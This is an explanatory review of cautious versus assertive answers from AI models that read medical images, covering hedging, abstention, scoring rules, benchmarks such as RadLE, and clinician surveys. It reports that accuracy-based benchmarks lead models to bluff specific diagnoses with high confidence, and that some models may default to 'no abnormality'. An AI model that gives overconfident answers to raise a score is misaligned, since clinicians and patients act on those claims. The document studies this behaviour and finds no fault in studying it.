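# Cautious and assertive answers from AI systems that read medical images

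## What makes an answer cautious or assertive

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Radiology is the medical specialty that diagnoses disease from X-rays, computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-ray measurements, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The two main ways doctors can use a VLM are to ask it questions about a scan and to have it draft the written report. In both cases, the output can be broad and hedged or narrow and definite. A broad answer is less likely to be wrong, but it gives the doctor less to act on. A narrow answer can guide treatment, but it can also misdirect treatment if it is wrong.

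### Questions and reports

*RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of these systems. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and a small adapter passes these to a large language model, which produces the text. Developers typically train the system first on captioned images, so that it learns to link what they show to words, and then on instructions and questions with their answers.

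In question answering, a doctor supplies an image and asks about it. The question may call for a yes or no, a choice among listed options, or free text, and its wording affects how much the answer asserts. The chest X-ray benchmark *HalluCXR* (2026) uses three prompts. One asks whether the image shows evidence of a named finding. Another asks for a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the image, which may lead a model to speculate when the image is normal. The third, for drafting reports, asks for all visible findings and adds: "Be specific about locations, severity, and notable features." A model that replies in broad terms has not followed that instruction.

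According to *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, a chest X-ray report has two main parts. The findings describe what is normal and abnormal in the image, and the impression gives a one-sentence summary. A finding is one clinical observation, such as "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung) or "no pneumothorax" (no air in the space around the lung). *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for scoring reports, defines a finding as the smallest piece of a report that can carry a clinical consequence, including normal statements as well as abnormal ones.

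Companies are now trying to bring report-drafting software into clinical use. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted its Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review, to Aidoc's First Read in June 2026. First Read drafts text for chest X-rays. Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software that November. The designation is still far from approval. In its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company describes its software as investigational and says that 16% of Breakthrough devices have reached the market.

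When an AI system drafts a report, a radiologist reads it first, with the scan open, and can edit the text before approving it for the clinician who ordered the scan. Clinicians, the main users of the finished report (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, *ReEvalMed*), rely on it for diagnosis and treatment. When an AI system answers questions about a scan, the clinician may type the question and read the answer with no radiologist in between. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, design their system for that situation, and it can decline to answer.

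To score a model, researchers usually compare its text with a reference report, the one a radiologist wrote for the same scan. This report is a good stand-in for the truth, but it can be wrong. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), expert raters checked human and generated reports side by side. They found clinically significant errors only in the human report in some cases, and only in the generated report in a considerable number of others.

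### One X-ray, five answers

In an invented case, a patient comes to an emergency department with a fever, and the chest X-ray shows a pale patch, which radiologists call an opacity, at the base of the right lung. The cause is either pneumonia or atelectasis. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, 2024) defines atelectasis as a partial or complete collapse of the lung. A tumor or an inhaled object can cause it by blocking an airway, and fluid can cause it by pressing on the lung from outside. Collapsed lung holds less air than healthy lung, and lung with pneumonia fills with infected fluid. Both are denser than healthy lung, so both look pale on the X-ray. CT separates the two more easily than a chest X-ray does, according to *Nosocomial Pneumonia in the Era of Multidrug-Resistance*, although other lung diseases can look like pneumonia even on CT. The distinction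 matters because antibiotics treat most pneumonias but not a blocked airway.

A VLM that receives this X-ray could produce any of five answers.

| Answer | If the truth is pneumonia | If the truth is atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| "No acute abnormality" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "There is an abnormality in the right lung" | Right | Right |
| "Right lower lobe opacity, which may represent pneumonia or atelectasis" | Right, cause left open | Right, cause left open |
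| "Right lower lobe pneumonia" | Right | Right about the place, wrong about the disease |
| "I cannot tell, a radiologist should read this" | No claim about the image | No claim about the image |

If only correctness counts, "there is an abnormality in the right lung" does as well as the longer hedged answer and better than the diagnosis. It would also be correct if the patch were a tumor, a scar or a bruise.

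### Detail, certainty and mention

The five answers differ in at least three ways, and a model can be cautious in one and assertive in another, so a single scale from "conservative" to "assertive" doesn't fully describe them.

Level of detail is how specific a claim is. "Right lower lobe pneumonia" entails "right lower lobe opacity", which entails "abnormality in the right lung", so the narrower claim can never be more probable than the broader one. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a real opacity at the right base, and a 60% chance that such an opacity is pneumonia. The diagnosis then has a 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, chance of being right, while the claim that there is an opacity has a 90% chance. Radiologists can also use terms that don't imply a diagnosis, some of which the Fleischner glossary marks as descriptors. One descriptor is "air bronchogram", which means air-filled airways that stand out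 against airless lung. The term applies whether the body has absorbed the lung's air, as in atelectasis, or fluid or tumor has replaced it. The feverish patient's X-ray doesn't show which of these happened.

Accuracy falls along the same scale. On CT and MRI questions from Butsanets and colleagues, the open model InternVL3.5-14B was right 74% of the time about whether an image showed any abnormality, 47% of the time when picking the disease from a list, and 12% of the time when naming the disease without a list. The format accounts for part of that drop, since random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones.

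An answer's stated certainty is separate from its level of detail. "Right lower lobe pneumonia", "probable right lower lobe pneumonia" and "possible right lower lobe pneumonia" are equally detailed and differ only in the hedge, the wording that lowers the certainty of the claim. Corbière and colleagues grade certainty (definite, probable or possible) separately from diagnosis. A hedge can also cover just part of a sentence. The answer with "may represent" states the opacity and its location outright and is tentative only about the cause. Whether a change of hedge matters depends on its size. Li and colleagues treat changing "radiographically indeterminate" to "Pneumonia exists" as a serious error, but changing a "possible infiltrate" to a likely one as harmless. Wienholt and colleagues warn that VLMs may present wrong findings with high verbal certainty.

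The remaining choice is whether to mention a finding at all. Every reader of scans, human or machine, has an assertion threshold, which is the amount of evidence required before a finding goes into the report. If the patch at the right base is faint, a reader with a high threshold leaves it out. When a report doesn't mention a disease, doctors tend to take that as a sign that the disease is absent, and Corbière and colleagues make the same inference in their scoring. The answer "I cannot tell, a radiologist should read this" also names no finding, but it doesn't suggest that disease is absent. It is an abstention, which means the model declines to answer and passes the case to a human.

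Because a model's tone and its threshold for reporting a finding are independent, the label "conservative" can fit models that behave in opposite ways. One model might list a possible nodule, a possible effusion and a possible fracture on every film, using a cautious tone but a very low threshold. Another might report only unmistakable findings and state them flatly. If a hospital asked for the more conservative model, the vendor could not tell which of the two it wanted.

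### Why "no acute abnormality" is a strong claim

"No acute abnormality" is logically one of the most assertive of the five answers, although it sounds modest because it names no disease and raises no alarm. Corbière and colleagues observe that a negative statement denies only what it names, so "no bowel obstruction" does not deny an inflamed colon. "No acute abnormality" denies every acute condition the film could show, including pneumonia, collapse and pneumothorax. It carries no hedge, and a single exception makes it false.

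How much a negative finding matters depends on the question the doctor wanted answered. When a doctor orders a CT scan to look for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, "no pulmonary embolism" directly answers that question. Corbière and colleagues therefore put getting this statement wrong, or leaving it out, in their most urgent class of errors. They treat a negative that answers no clinical question as routine. The feverish patient is closer to the embolism case, since the doctor ordered the film to look for an infection. If the report says "no acute abnormality", the doctor may stop looking for pneumonia and send the patient home. This is a practical risk with VLMs because some may answer "no abnormality" by default, as Butsanets and colleagues suspect GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do.

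### Types of error

Most counts of errors in generated reports go back to a scheme from Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. They gave six radiologists the reference reports for 50 chest X-rays, with four candidate reports for each, and asked them to count errors by type. Suppose the reference report for the feverish patient is "small right lower lobe pneumonia". The types then look like this:

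- An unsupported finding is an abnormality that the model asserts and the reference does not contain, such as an added "right pleural effusion".
- An omission is a finding in the reference that the model leaves out. "No acute abnormality" omits the pneumonia.
- "Small left lower lobe pneumonia" has the wrong location.
- "Extensive right lower lobe pneumonia" has the wrong severity.

Two further types concern comparisons with earlier scans, which a candidate report may invent or leave out.

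The scheme has no obvious category for a report of "right lower lobe pneumonia" when the truth is atelectasis, because the opacity is real and in the right place and only the diagnosis is wrong. Later schemes can account for this kind of error. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) adds categories for reading too much or too little into a finding that both reports contain. Corbière and colleagues match two findings whenever they concern the same structure and abnormality, whatever diagnosis each report attaches, and then grade the diagnosis separately, so the model would get credit for seeing the opacity and be marked down for calling it pneumonia.

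A clinically significant error is one that would change the patient's management or follow-up, and radiologists rate fewer errors as significant than one might expect. Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert errors into CT reports, all meant to be significant, and then had radiologists read the reports without knowing what had been inserted. The radiologists logged 1,582 errors and rated 29% of them significant. Radiologists also disagree about how many significant errors a report contains. Li and colleagues measured the correlation between the six ReXVal readers' counts of significant errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average correlation between two readers ranged from 0.32 to 0.55 for false findings and from 0.24 to 0.40 for wrong severity, depending on the set of reports. Small differences between models on such counts therefore deserve little trust.

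### Detailed wording and diagnostic specificity

"Right lower lobe pneumonia" is a specific answer in the everyday sense, but "specificity" has a different meaning in medical testing. Diagnostic specificity is the share of patients without a condition who test negative. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who test positive.

*The yield of chest X-ray or ultra-low-dose chest-CT in emergency department patients* supplies real numbers. The patients had a suspected lung infection but no respiratory symptoms or signs, and doctors settled the true diagnosis by day 28. For the 111 patients who had a chest X-ray, the results were:

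| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray positive for pneumonia | 4 | 6 |
| X-ray negative for pneumonia | 4 | 97 |

The X-ray reading detected 4 of 8 pneumonias, a sensitivity of 50%, and correctly ruled out pneumonia in 97 of the 103 patients without it, a diagnostic specificity of 94%. The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because there were only eight pneumonias, and detecting one more would have raised it to 63%. However, *Concordance of chest x-ray with chest CT by body mass index* cites a much larger study with similar results. In 3,423 emergency patients who had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan, X-rays had a sensitivity of 44% and a diagnostic specificity of 93% for lung opacities, with CT as the standard. Even an expert's "no acute abnormality" on a chest X-ray is therefore weaker evidence against disease than it seems.

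A program that ignored the image and printed "no pneumonia" for all 111 patients would be right 103 times, or 93% of the time, compared with 91% for the actual X-ray readings. Its diagnostic specificity would be 100% and its sensitivity zero. A program that printed "right lower lobe pneumonia" for everyone would have the most detailed wording but a diagnostic specificity of zero. Lowering the assertion threshold moves a model from the first extreme toward the second, so it detects more disease but raises more false alarms. Better evidence can make this tradeoff less severe. Among patients in the same study who had a low-dose CT instead, the scan detected 13 of 14 pneumonias and was correctly read as negative in 91 of the 102 patients without pneumonia.

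### Three views and four questions

Views differ in three main ways on how a VLM should answer in a case like the feverish patient's. Advocates of caution want the model to claim less, or hand the case to a radiologist, when it is unsure. Advocates of commitment hold that a vague answer does too little to help the doctor who has to treat the patient. Others would decide claim by claim, adding a detail when the benefit of getting it right outweighs the harm of getting it wrong.

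Much of the disagreement is about factual questions. Do the usual scoring methods reward or penalize vague, hedged and missing claims? When a model asserts more, does it detect more disease or mostly add false findings? Can a model identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong? Do radiologists and clinicians act differently on a hedged answer than on a confident one?

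## The case for caution: when unsure, say less or pass the case on

Suppose the patch on the feverish patient's X-ray is a part of the lung that collapsed because a tumor blocked the airway. A VLM that answers "right lower lobe pneumonia" gives the doctor a reason to prescribe antibiotics and send the patient home. The antibiotics won't help, and because the doctor now has an explanation for the fever, they may stop looking for another cause until the patient comes back sicker. If the VLM had answered "I cannot tell, a radiologist should read this", a radiologist would have read the film, as in a hospital without a VLM.

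Advocates of caution point out that a wrong answer can make a patient's care worse than it would have been without AI, while withholding an answer loses some time but leaves the patient with ordinary care.

In radiology, researchers at the CRASH Lab (Centre for Responsible Autonomous Systems in Healthcare) at Ashoka University in India hold this view. Their test, Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), asks for diagnoses of difficult scans. In their paper on its first version, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) cautioned against using general-purpose AI models in clinics without supervision. The lab has since rebuilt the test to measure whether a model can recognize the cases it should leave to a human. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the team holds that an AI system needs this ability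 before it makes any decisions on its own.

The same reasoning appears outside medicine. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) study language models that check scientific claims against evidence. They argue that a wrong conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion, particularly when the evidence is incomplete or weak. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's guidance for its own models ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

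### How sure a model should be before it answers

Using that ranking to decide when to answer also requires knowing how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In the 1950s, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out a rule for this decision for machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. Statisticians call the choice not to answer a reject option.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

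p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this number is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > L / (1 + L)

If an error costs as much as a right answer earns (L = 1), the threshold is 1/2. If it costs four times as much, the threshold is 4/5. At L = 9, a single wrong answer cancels nine right ones, and the model needs to be more than 90% likely to be right. In the feverish patient's case, the chance of a real opacity was 90% and the chance that "right lower lobe pneumonia" was correct was 54%. The expected scores are:

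| Penalty L | Threshold for answering | "Right lower lobe pneumonia" (54%) | "Right lower lobe opacity" (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.08 | +0.80 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.30 | +0.50 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.60 | 0 |

The model should diagnose pneumonia if the penalty for an error is small, and withhold the diagnosis if the penalty is four times the reward for a right answer. The table simplifies by giving both claims the same reward when correct, although a correct diagnosis is more useful to the doctor than a correct "opacity".

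L depends on the disease, the treatment and the person who will act on the answer, so it cannot be determined from the image alone. It can also differ between two errors about the same patient. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that wrongly endorsing a scientific claim is worse than wrongly rejecting it, and that both are worse than abstaining. In an emergency department, the worse mistake is often to miss an abnormality, so "no acute abnormality" should have a high L and a high threshold. Under Chow's rule, a model with low confidence should therefore pass the case on rather than call the film normal.

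The rule also assumes that abstaining carries no penalty. If the hospital has no radiologist at night, a withheld answer may delay treatment by hours. If the penalty for that delay is d points, the threshold for answering falls to (L − d) / (1 + L). With L = 4 and a penalty of half a point, the model should answer when it is more than 70% likely to be right, instead of 80%. The argument for caution is therefore weaker the longer a patient would have to wait for a radiologist.

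### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of AI models set L, the penalty for a wrong answer, at zero. They report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero. Chow's threshold is then 0 / (1 + 0), or zero, so the model should answer however unsure it is. A diagnosis with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while an abstention scores zero.

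Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a grader gives 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never a model's best response, whatever its beliefs about the correct answer. They compare the models to students who bluff on exams, and observe that bluffs tend to be specific. For example, a student who knows only that the date was sometime in autumn writes "September 30". A model gives the same kind of answer when it reports "right lower lobe pneumonia" from a film that supports only "opacity".

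Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. This scoring can greatly affect a leaderboard. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

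Developers use leaderboard scores to choose training data, designs and finished models. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, since some of the withheld answers were right, so a developer who judged the safeguard by accuracy would reject it.

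Better models would not remove the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that some questions have no available answer, so accuracy can't reach 100%. A model can still avoid errors by abstaining. The feverish patient's X-ray may not show whether the patient has pneumonia or atelectasis. In that case, a stronger model could better estimate the odds of each but still couldn't tell which one the patient has.

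Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalize errors and state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. A tester who wants answers only above a confidence t sets the penalty at t / (1 − t), which is Chow's formula solved for L. A 75% threshold needs a penalty of 3. (The 2025 version prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Giving a fraction t of a point for each abstention, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

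However, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be large enough to make abstaining worthwhile. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tests open language models on the MIR, the Spanish exam that doctors take to enter specialist training. The exam deducts points for wrong answers (L = 1/3), so answering breaks even at a 1/4 chance of being right. With four options per question, this penalty only cancels the expected gain from blind guessing. A model that divides its confidence among four options must give at least one of them 25% or more, so by its own estimates it never gains by leaving a question blank. To find cases where abstaining might raise the score, the researchers had to replace the model's stated confidence with how often it had been right at that level of confidence on its seven other exams. The exam's designers had reason to choose a mild penalty, since they want to rank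 candidates by knowledge, but a test of whether a model is safe to use on patients needs a larger one.

### Radiology's Last Exam

The first version of RadLE, from September 2025, rewarded guessing too. Datta and colleagues collected 50 hard cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each had one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. They prompted the models for "the single most specific final diagnosis" and ruled out any statement of uncertainty. An exact match earned 1 point and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

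Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. The best of five AI models, GPT-5, scored 30%, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 1%. These scores couldn't show how dangerous the errors were, because the prompt had forbidden the models to flag a doubtful answer. The accuracy gap also narrowed quickly. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave Google's new model the same cases and prompt. It scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through its programming interface, ahead of the trainees.

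RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases, and its first results cover 16 models and a panel of radiologists. According to The Decoder, each reader either gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know", which scores zero. At high confidence, a right answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

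Other models led on the test's two other measures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy, close to that of the human experts. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on the handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. A hospital could reasonably prefer any of the three, since accuracy may matter most if a radiologist will check every answer, while a good handover matters more if the model clears some cases alone.

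The results partly support the argument for caution. The best model was nearly as accurate as the experts, so knowledge alone doesn't explain why every model trailed them on the confidence-weighted score. The likely reason is that the models gave wrong answers with high confidence. The researchers found that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. The problem was worst among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and among models trained specifically for medicine, so training on medical data evidently doesn't teach a model when to abstain. Both groups attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

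It is less certain how far this applies to everyday practice. Datta and colleagues deliberately filled the first version with cases that separate experts from novices. Abstaining is the better choice more often on such cases than on a normal day's chest X-rays, where most answers are easier.

### Scores that reward honest confidence

RadLE 2.0 asks for a level of confidence as well as an answer, so its scoring should encourage models to state their confidence honestly. Whether it does depends on the exact points. The maximum of 2,000 over 200 cases works out at 10 points per case. Suppose the points rise evenly with confidence, so that each level adds 2.5 to the gain for a right answer and 2.5 to the loss for a wrong one. At confidence level k, the expected score is

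2.5k × p − 2.5k × (1 − p) = 2.5k × (2p − 1)

If p is above one half, the expected score grows with k, so the best choice is always level 4. If p is below one half, every level above 0 loses points on average, and "I don't know" is at least as good as any answer, so levels 1 to 3 are never the best choice. A model with a 54% chance of being right expects 0.2 points at level 1 and 0.8 at level 4. It should therefore state the same top confidence as a model with a 95% chance, although a doctor would want to treat those two answers very differently. The same result follows whenever the loss equals the gain at every level and both rise with confidence, even if the steps between levels are uneven.

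The RadLE team argues that a confident misdiagnosis is far more dangerous than an admission of uncertainty. But its score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one (L = 1), so a model can expect to gain points by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the team believes that a wrong diagnosis does four times as much harm as a right one does good, its score should favor answering only when a model is more than 80% sure.

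Statisticians call a score "proper" if the best strategy is to state one's true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is a penalty, so lower is better. A model that states a probability q pays (1 − q)² if its answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of the expected penalty with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero only when q equals p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states the true chance. If that chance is 54%, the expected penalty is about 0.25 for stating 54% and 0.46 for stating 100%. Exaggerating raises the expected penalty because the error is squared, so each further step toward certainty adds more to the penalty for being wrong than the step before.

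A scale with a few confidence levels can work in a similar way. Suppose each step up the scale adds 1 point to the gain for a right answer, while successive steps add 1, 4 and 9 points to the loss for a wrong one. By Chow's rule, the steps are worth taking when confidence is above 50%, 80% and 90%, respectively. A model with 85% confidence does best by stopping at the second step, and the doctor can infer from the stated level roughly how likely the answer is to be right.

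Improper scores are easy to design by accident. *VB* (2026), a benchmark in which models judge whether a claim is visibly true or false in a photograph, gives a model a score equal to its stated confidence if it is right, zero if it is wrong, and 0.25 if it abstains. The researchers chose this scoring to give abstention some value. But because a wrong answer scores zero at any confidence, a model never lowers its score by stating 100%. With only two possible answers, a random guess at 100% confidence scores 0.5 on average, twice the score for abstaining.

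Developers can also train models with proper scores. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) does this for models that draft radiology reports, so that radiologists can review the low-confidence statements first. It uses a logarithmic score, which in its standard form penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. The penalty for a wrong claim is 2.3 if the model was 90% sure and 4.6 if it was 99% sure.

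A model's stated confidence can be accurate even when its answers aren't useful. A model that gave a wrong diagnosis for every scan and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect Brier score, so a test has to report accuracy as well.

### Why coverage belongs beside error

The main objection to caution is that a system could avoid every error by abstaining on every scan, but it would then help no one. On RadLE 2.0, such a system would score zero, which is better than any model whose confident errors outweigh its right answers. A more realistic worry is that a vendor could advertise a very low error rate for a system that answers only the easiest films.

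Advocates of caution reply that a test should report both coverage, the share of cases that the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that always abstains is then easy to recognize as useless because its coverage is zero.

Combining the two numbers into one score can hide the difference again. If a top-confidence answer on RadLE 2.0 gains 10 points when right and loses 10 when wrong, a reader who gets 100 cases right at top confidence and abstains on the other 100 scores 1,000. A reader who answers all 200 at top confidence, getting 150 right and giving 50 patients a wrong diagnosis, also scores 1,000.

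Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an example with two models. A reticent model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. A talkative model answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The reticent model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the talkative one. But the talkative model has an accuracy of 72%, against 4.95%. Chow's scoring shows how the choice between them depends on the penalty. For every 100 questions, they would score:

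| Penalty L | Reticent model | Talkative model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 64 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 40 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 0 |

The reticent model scores higher only when the penalty for an error is more than about 8.4 times the credit for a right answer. Even then, it may not be better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, because the talkative model might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only the 5% of answers it was surest of. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at matched coverage, which means they make both answer the same share of questions and see which makes fewer errors. Without that check, a model can look more careful simply by answering less, since even withholding answers at random lowers the share of all questions that it gets wrong.

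If a system has an adjustable confidence threshold, testers can plot its risk at every level of coverage. A hospital could then find the largest coverage at which the risk stays acceptable. Risk falls as coverage shrinks only if the system's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In tests by Abdaljalil and colleagues on scientific and biomedical questions, six language models differed only modestly in accuracy, but withholding the least confident answers cut the risk substantially for all of them. Those models read text, and a VLM's confidence about a scan may be less informative.

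The adjustable threshold also lets a hospital change how cautious the system is without retraining it, and choose a stricter setting for a suspected embolism than for a routine check. Some developers instead train abstention into the model, for example by rewarding right answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a model of this kind with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed. A hospital that wanted a more cautious system might therefore not get one by asking the vendor to raise the penalty and retrain.

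Coverage also determines how much work the system saves. If it answers 5% of films, radiologists still have to read the other 95%, which will tend to be the harder ones. Whether passing these on protects patients depends on how well radiologists read them. An article on the Israeli news site ynet, *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"; גואטה, 2026), reports that in a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital, professionals diagnosed about 37% of difficult X-rays correctly, while their confidence stayed very high.

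This weakens the assumption that handing a case over is safe. Suppose the human always answers, is right with probability h, and makes errors that do as much harm as the model's. Handing over then has an expected score of h − (1 − h)L instead of 0. L drops out when we compare this with the model's own expected score, so the model should answer whenever p is larger than h. On a film where the human has a 37% chance of being right, a model with a 54% chance should answer, however harmful errors are. Advocates of caution can reply that a doctor has options the model lacks, such as ordering a CT scan. But doctors order another scan when they have doubts, and the readers in the Israeli study had few doubts.

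## The case for commitment: a vague answer fails the reader

Advocates of commitment argue from the needs of the doctor who has to act on the answer. A doctor who orders a chest X-ray for a feverish patient already suspects a problem in the chest. "There is an abnormality in the right lung" confirms that suspicion but doesn't help the doctor choose between antibiotics, a CT scan and a search for a blocked airway.

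Radiologists have complained for a century that their own reports are too vague. In 1923, the Kentucky radiologist Charles Enfield wrote that the ideal report "commits the roentgenologist [radiologist] to his opinion". Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, quotes Enfield and adds that a radiologist can seem never to be wrong by never reporting anything definite. If the radiologist doesn't say what a finding is, a clinician who usually has less training in reading images has to decide.

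### Honest doubt and evasive hedging

In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026), a radiologist in Bristol, England, wants committed reports that clinicians can easily act on. This doesn't require certainty, since nearly every scan leaves some doubt. McCoubrie objects to hedging, but defines it more narrowly than this report has so far, using the radiologist Ferris Hall's definition: "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". Brady quotes a blunter rule: "Get off the fence or explain why you are on it."

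For the feverish patient, an honest report might read: "Right lower lobe opacity. Pneumonia is more likely than collapse, but the two cannot be distinguished on this film. CT may help." This leaves the cause open, but it gives a location, ranks the two causes and suggests a next step. "There is an abnormality in the right lung" omits even the lobe, which the film shows.

The UK's Royal College of Radiologists took a similar position in its 2018 standards. McCoubrie reports that the college wanted every report to answer the clinical question and, if it described an abnormality, to offer a likely diagnosis, even if only a tentative one or a list of candidates.

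McCoubrie prefers that radiologists explain their doubt in the report's conclusion, in the words they would use to a colleague in person. McCoubrie also considers three other ways to express doubt, but few hospitals have adopted standard vocabularies, formal grading systems cover few conditions, and meetings of specialists have time to discuss few patients.

Some hedges are easy to overlook. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, give the example "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level". This sounds reassuring but leaves open the possibility of clots in the smaller arteries. The limit may be honest, for example if the scan was poor, but a hurried reader may not notice it. Such doubt is common. Radiologists classed 35 of the study's 173 embolism reports, or 20%, as less than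 definite.

Other phrases annoy clinicians because the radiologist seems to be handing the work back. A radiologist who writes "clinical correlation recommended" is asking the clinician to interpret the finding in light of the patient's condition, which a clinician would do anyway. Brady cites a survey in which 28% of clinicians and 26% of radiologists considered the phrase meaningless, a hedge or an attempt to shift responsibility.

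### What clinicians ask for

Surveys support the claim that clinicians want a diagnosis. Thormahlen, Wessels and Viljoen (2024), in *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, questioned 146 clinicians at a large hospital in Johannesburg. About 90% preferred a diagnosis in the report's final comment, and 92% rejected reports that listed findings with no final comment. Only 28.5% agreed that reports always answered their clinical question, although 92% of the 26 radiologists surveyed said they answered the question whenever the request form included one.

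The wording of a radiology report's conclusion matters because physicians often copy it unchanged. In a French survey of 1,253 physicians by Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026), *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, 56% said they copied the radiologist's conclusion word for word into the patient's record, and 17% read only the conclusion. A vague conclusion can therefore stay in a patient's record for years, but so can a confident mistake. The percentages are rough, since only 7.4% of the physicians contacted replied and most respondents were under 35.

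Physicians who want a diagnosis may also want to see the alternatives. Ignácio, de Souza and colleagues (2018), in *Radiology report*, asked 70 physicians at a Brazilian university hospital about reports that list several possible diagnoses. About 76% found such lists helpful, and another 17% found them helpful if each diagnosis came with a percentage. At most 7% wanted only the main diagnosis. Most of them would presumably prefer "pneumonia or atelectasis" to "pneumonia" for the feverish patient, at least when the film supports both.

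Dissatisfaction is also far from universal. In *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, a survey in rural medicine, 86% of clinicians agreed that radiology reports are easy to understand.

Preferences don't show whether patients do better when reports give a definite answer. Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, cite two findings that come closer to showing this. In one, follow-up imaging was 75% likely after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% likely after "benign cyst". In the other, children in an emergency department had more CT scans and longer stays when their ultrasound reports were uncertain.

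Zafar and colleagues conclude that firmer wording could have prevented the extra CT scans. But children with unclear ultrasounds are probably harder to diagnose, and would need more tests however the radiologist phrased the report. The cyst comparison isolates the effect of wording better, but the extra scan is a waste only if the lesion really is a cyst. If it is a tumor, the hedged report leads the doctor to find it.

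### How readers understand "probable" and "cannot exclude"

Even an honest hedge fails if the clinician misunderstands it. Older studies suggested that this happens often. According to *Communication in radiology*, radiologists and referring physicians agreed poorly when they ranked common phrases from most to least certain. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging describes a survey in which 20 radiologists and 20 internists varied significantly in the probabilities they attached to phrases from Stanford Hospital chest X-ray reports, such as "probable" and "may represent".

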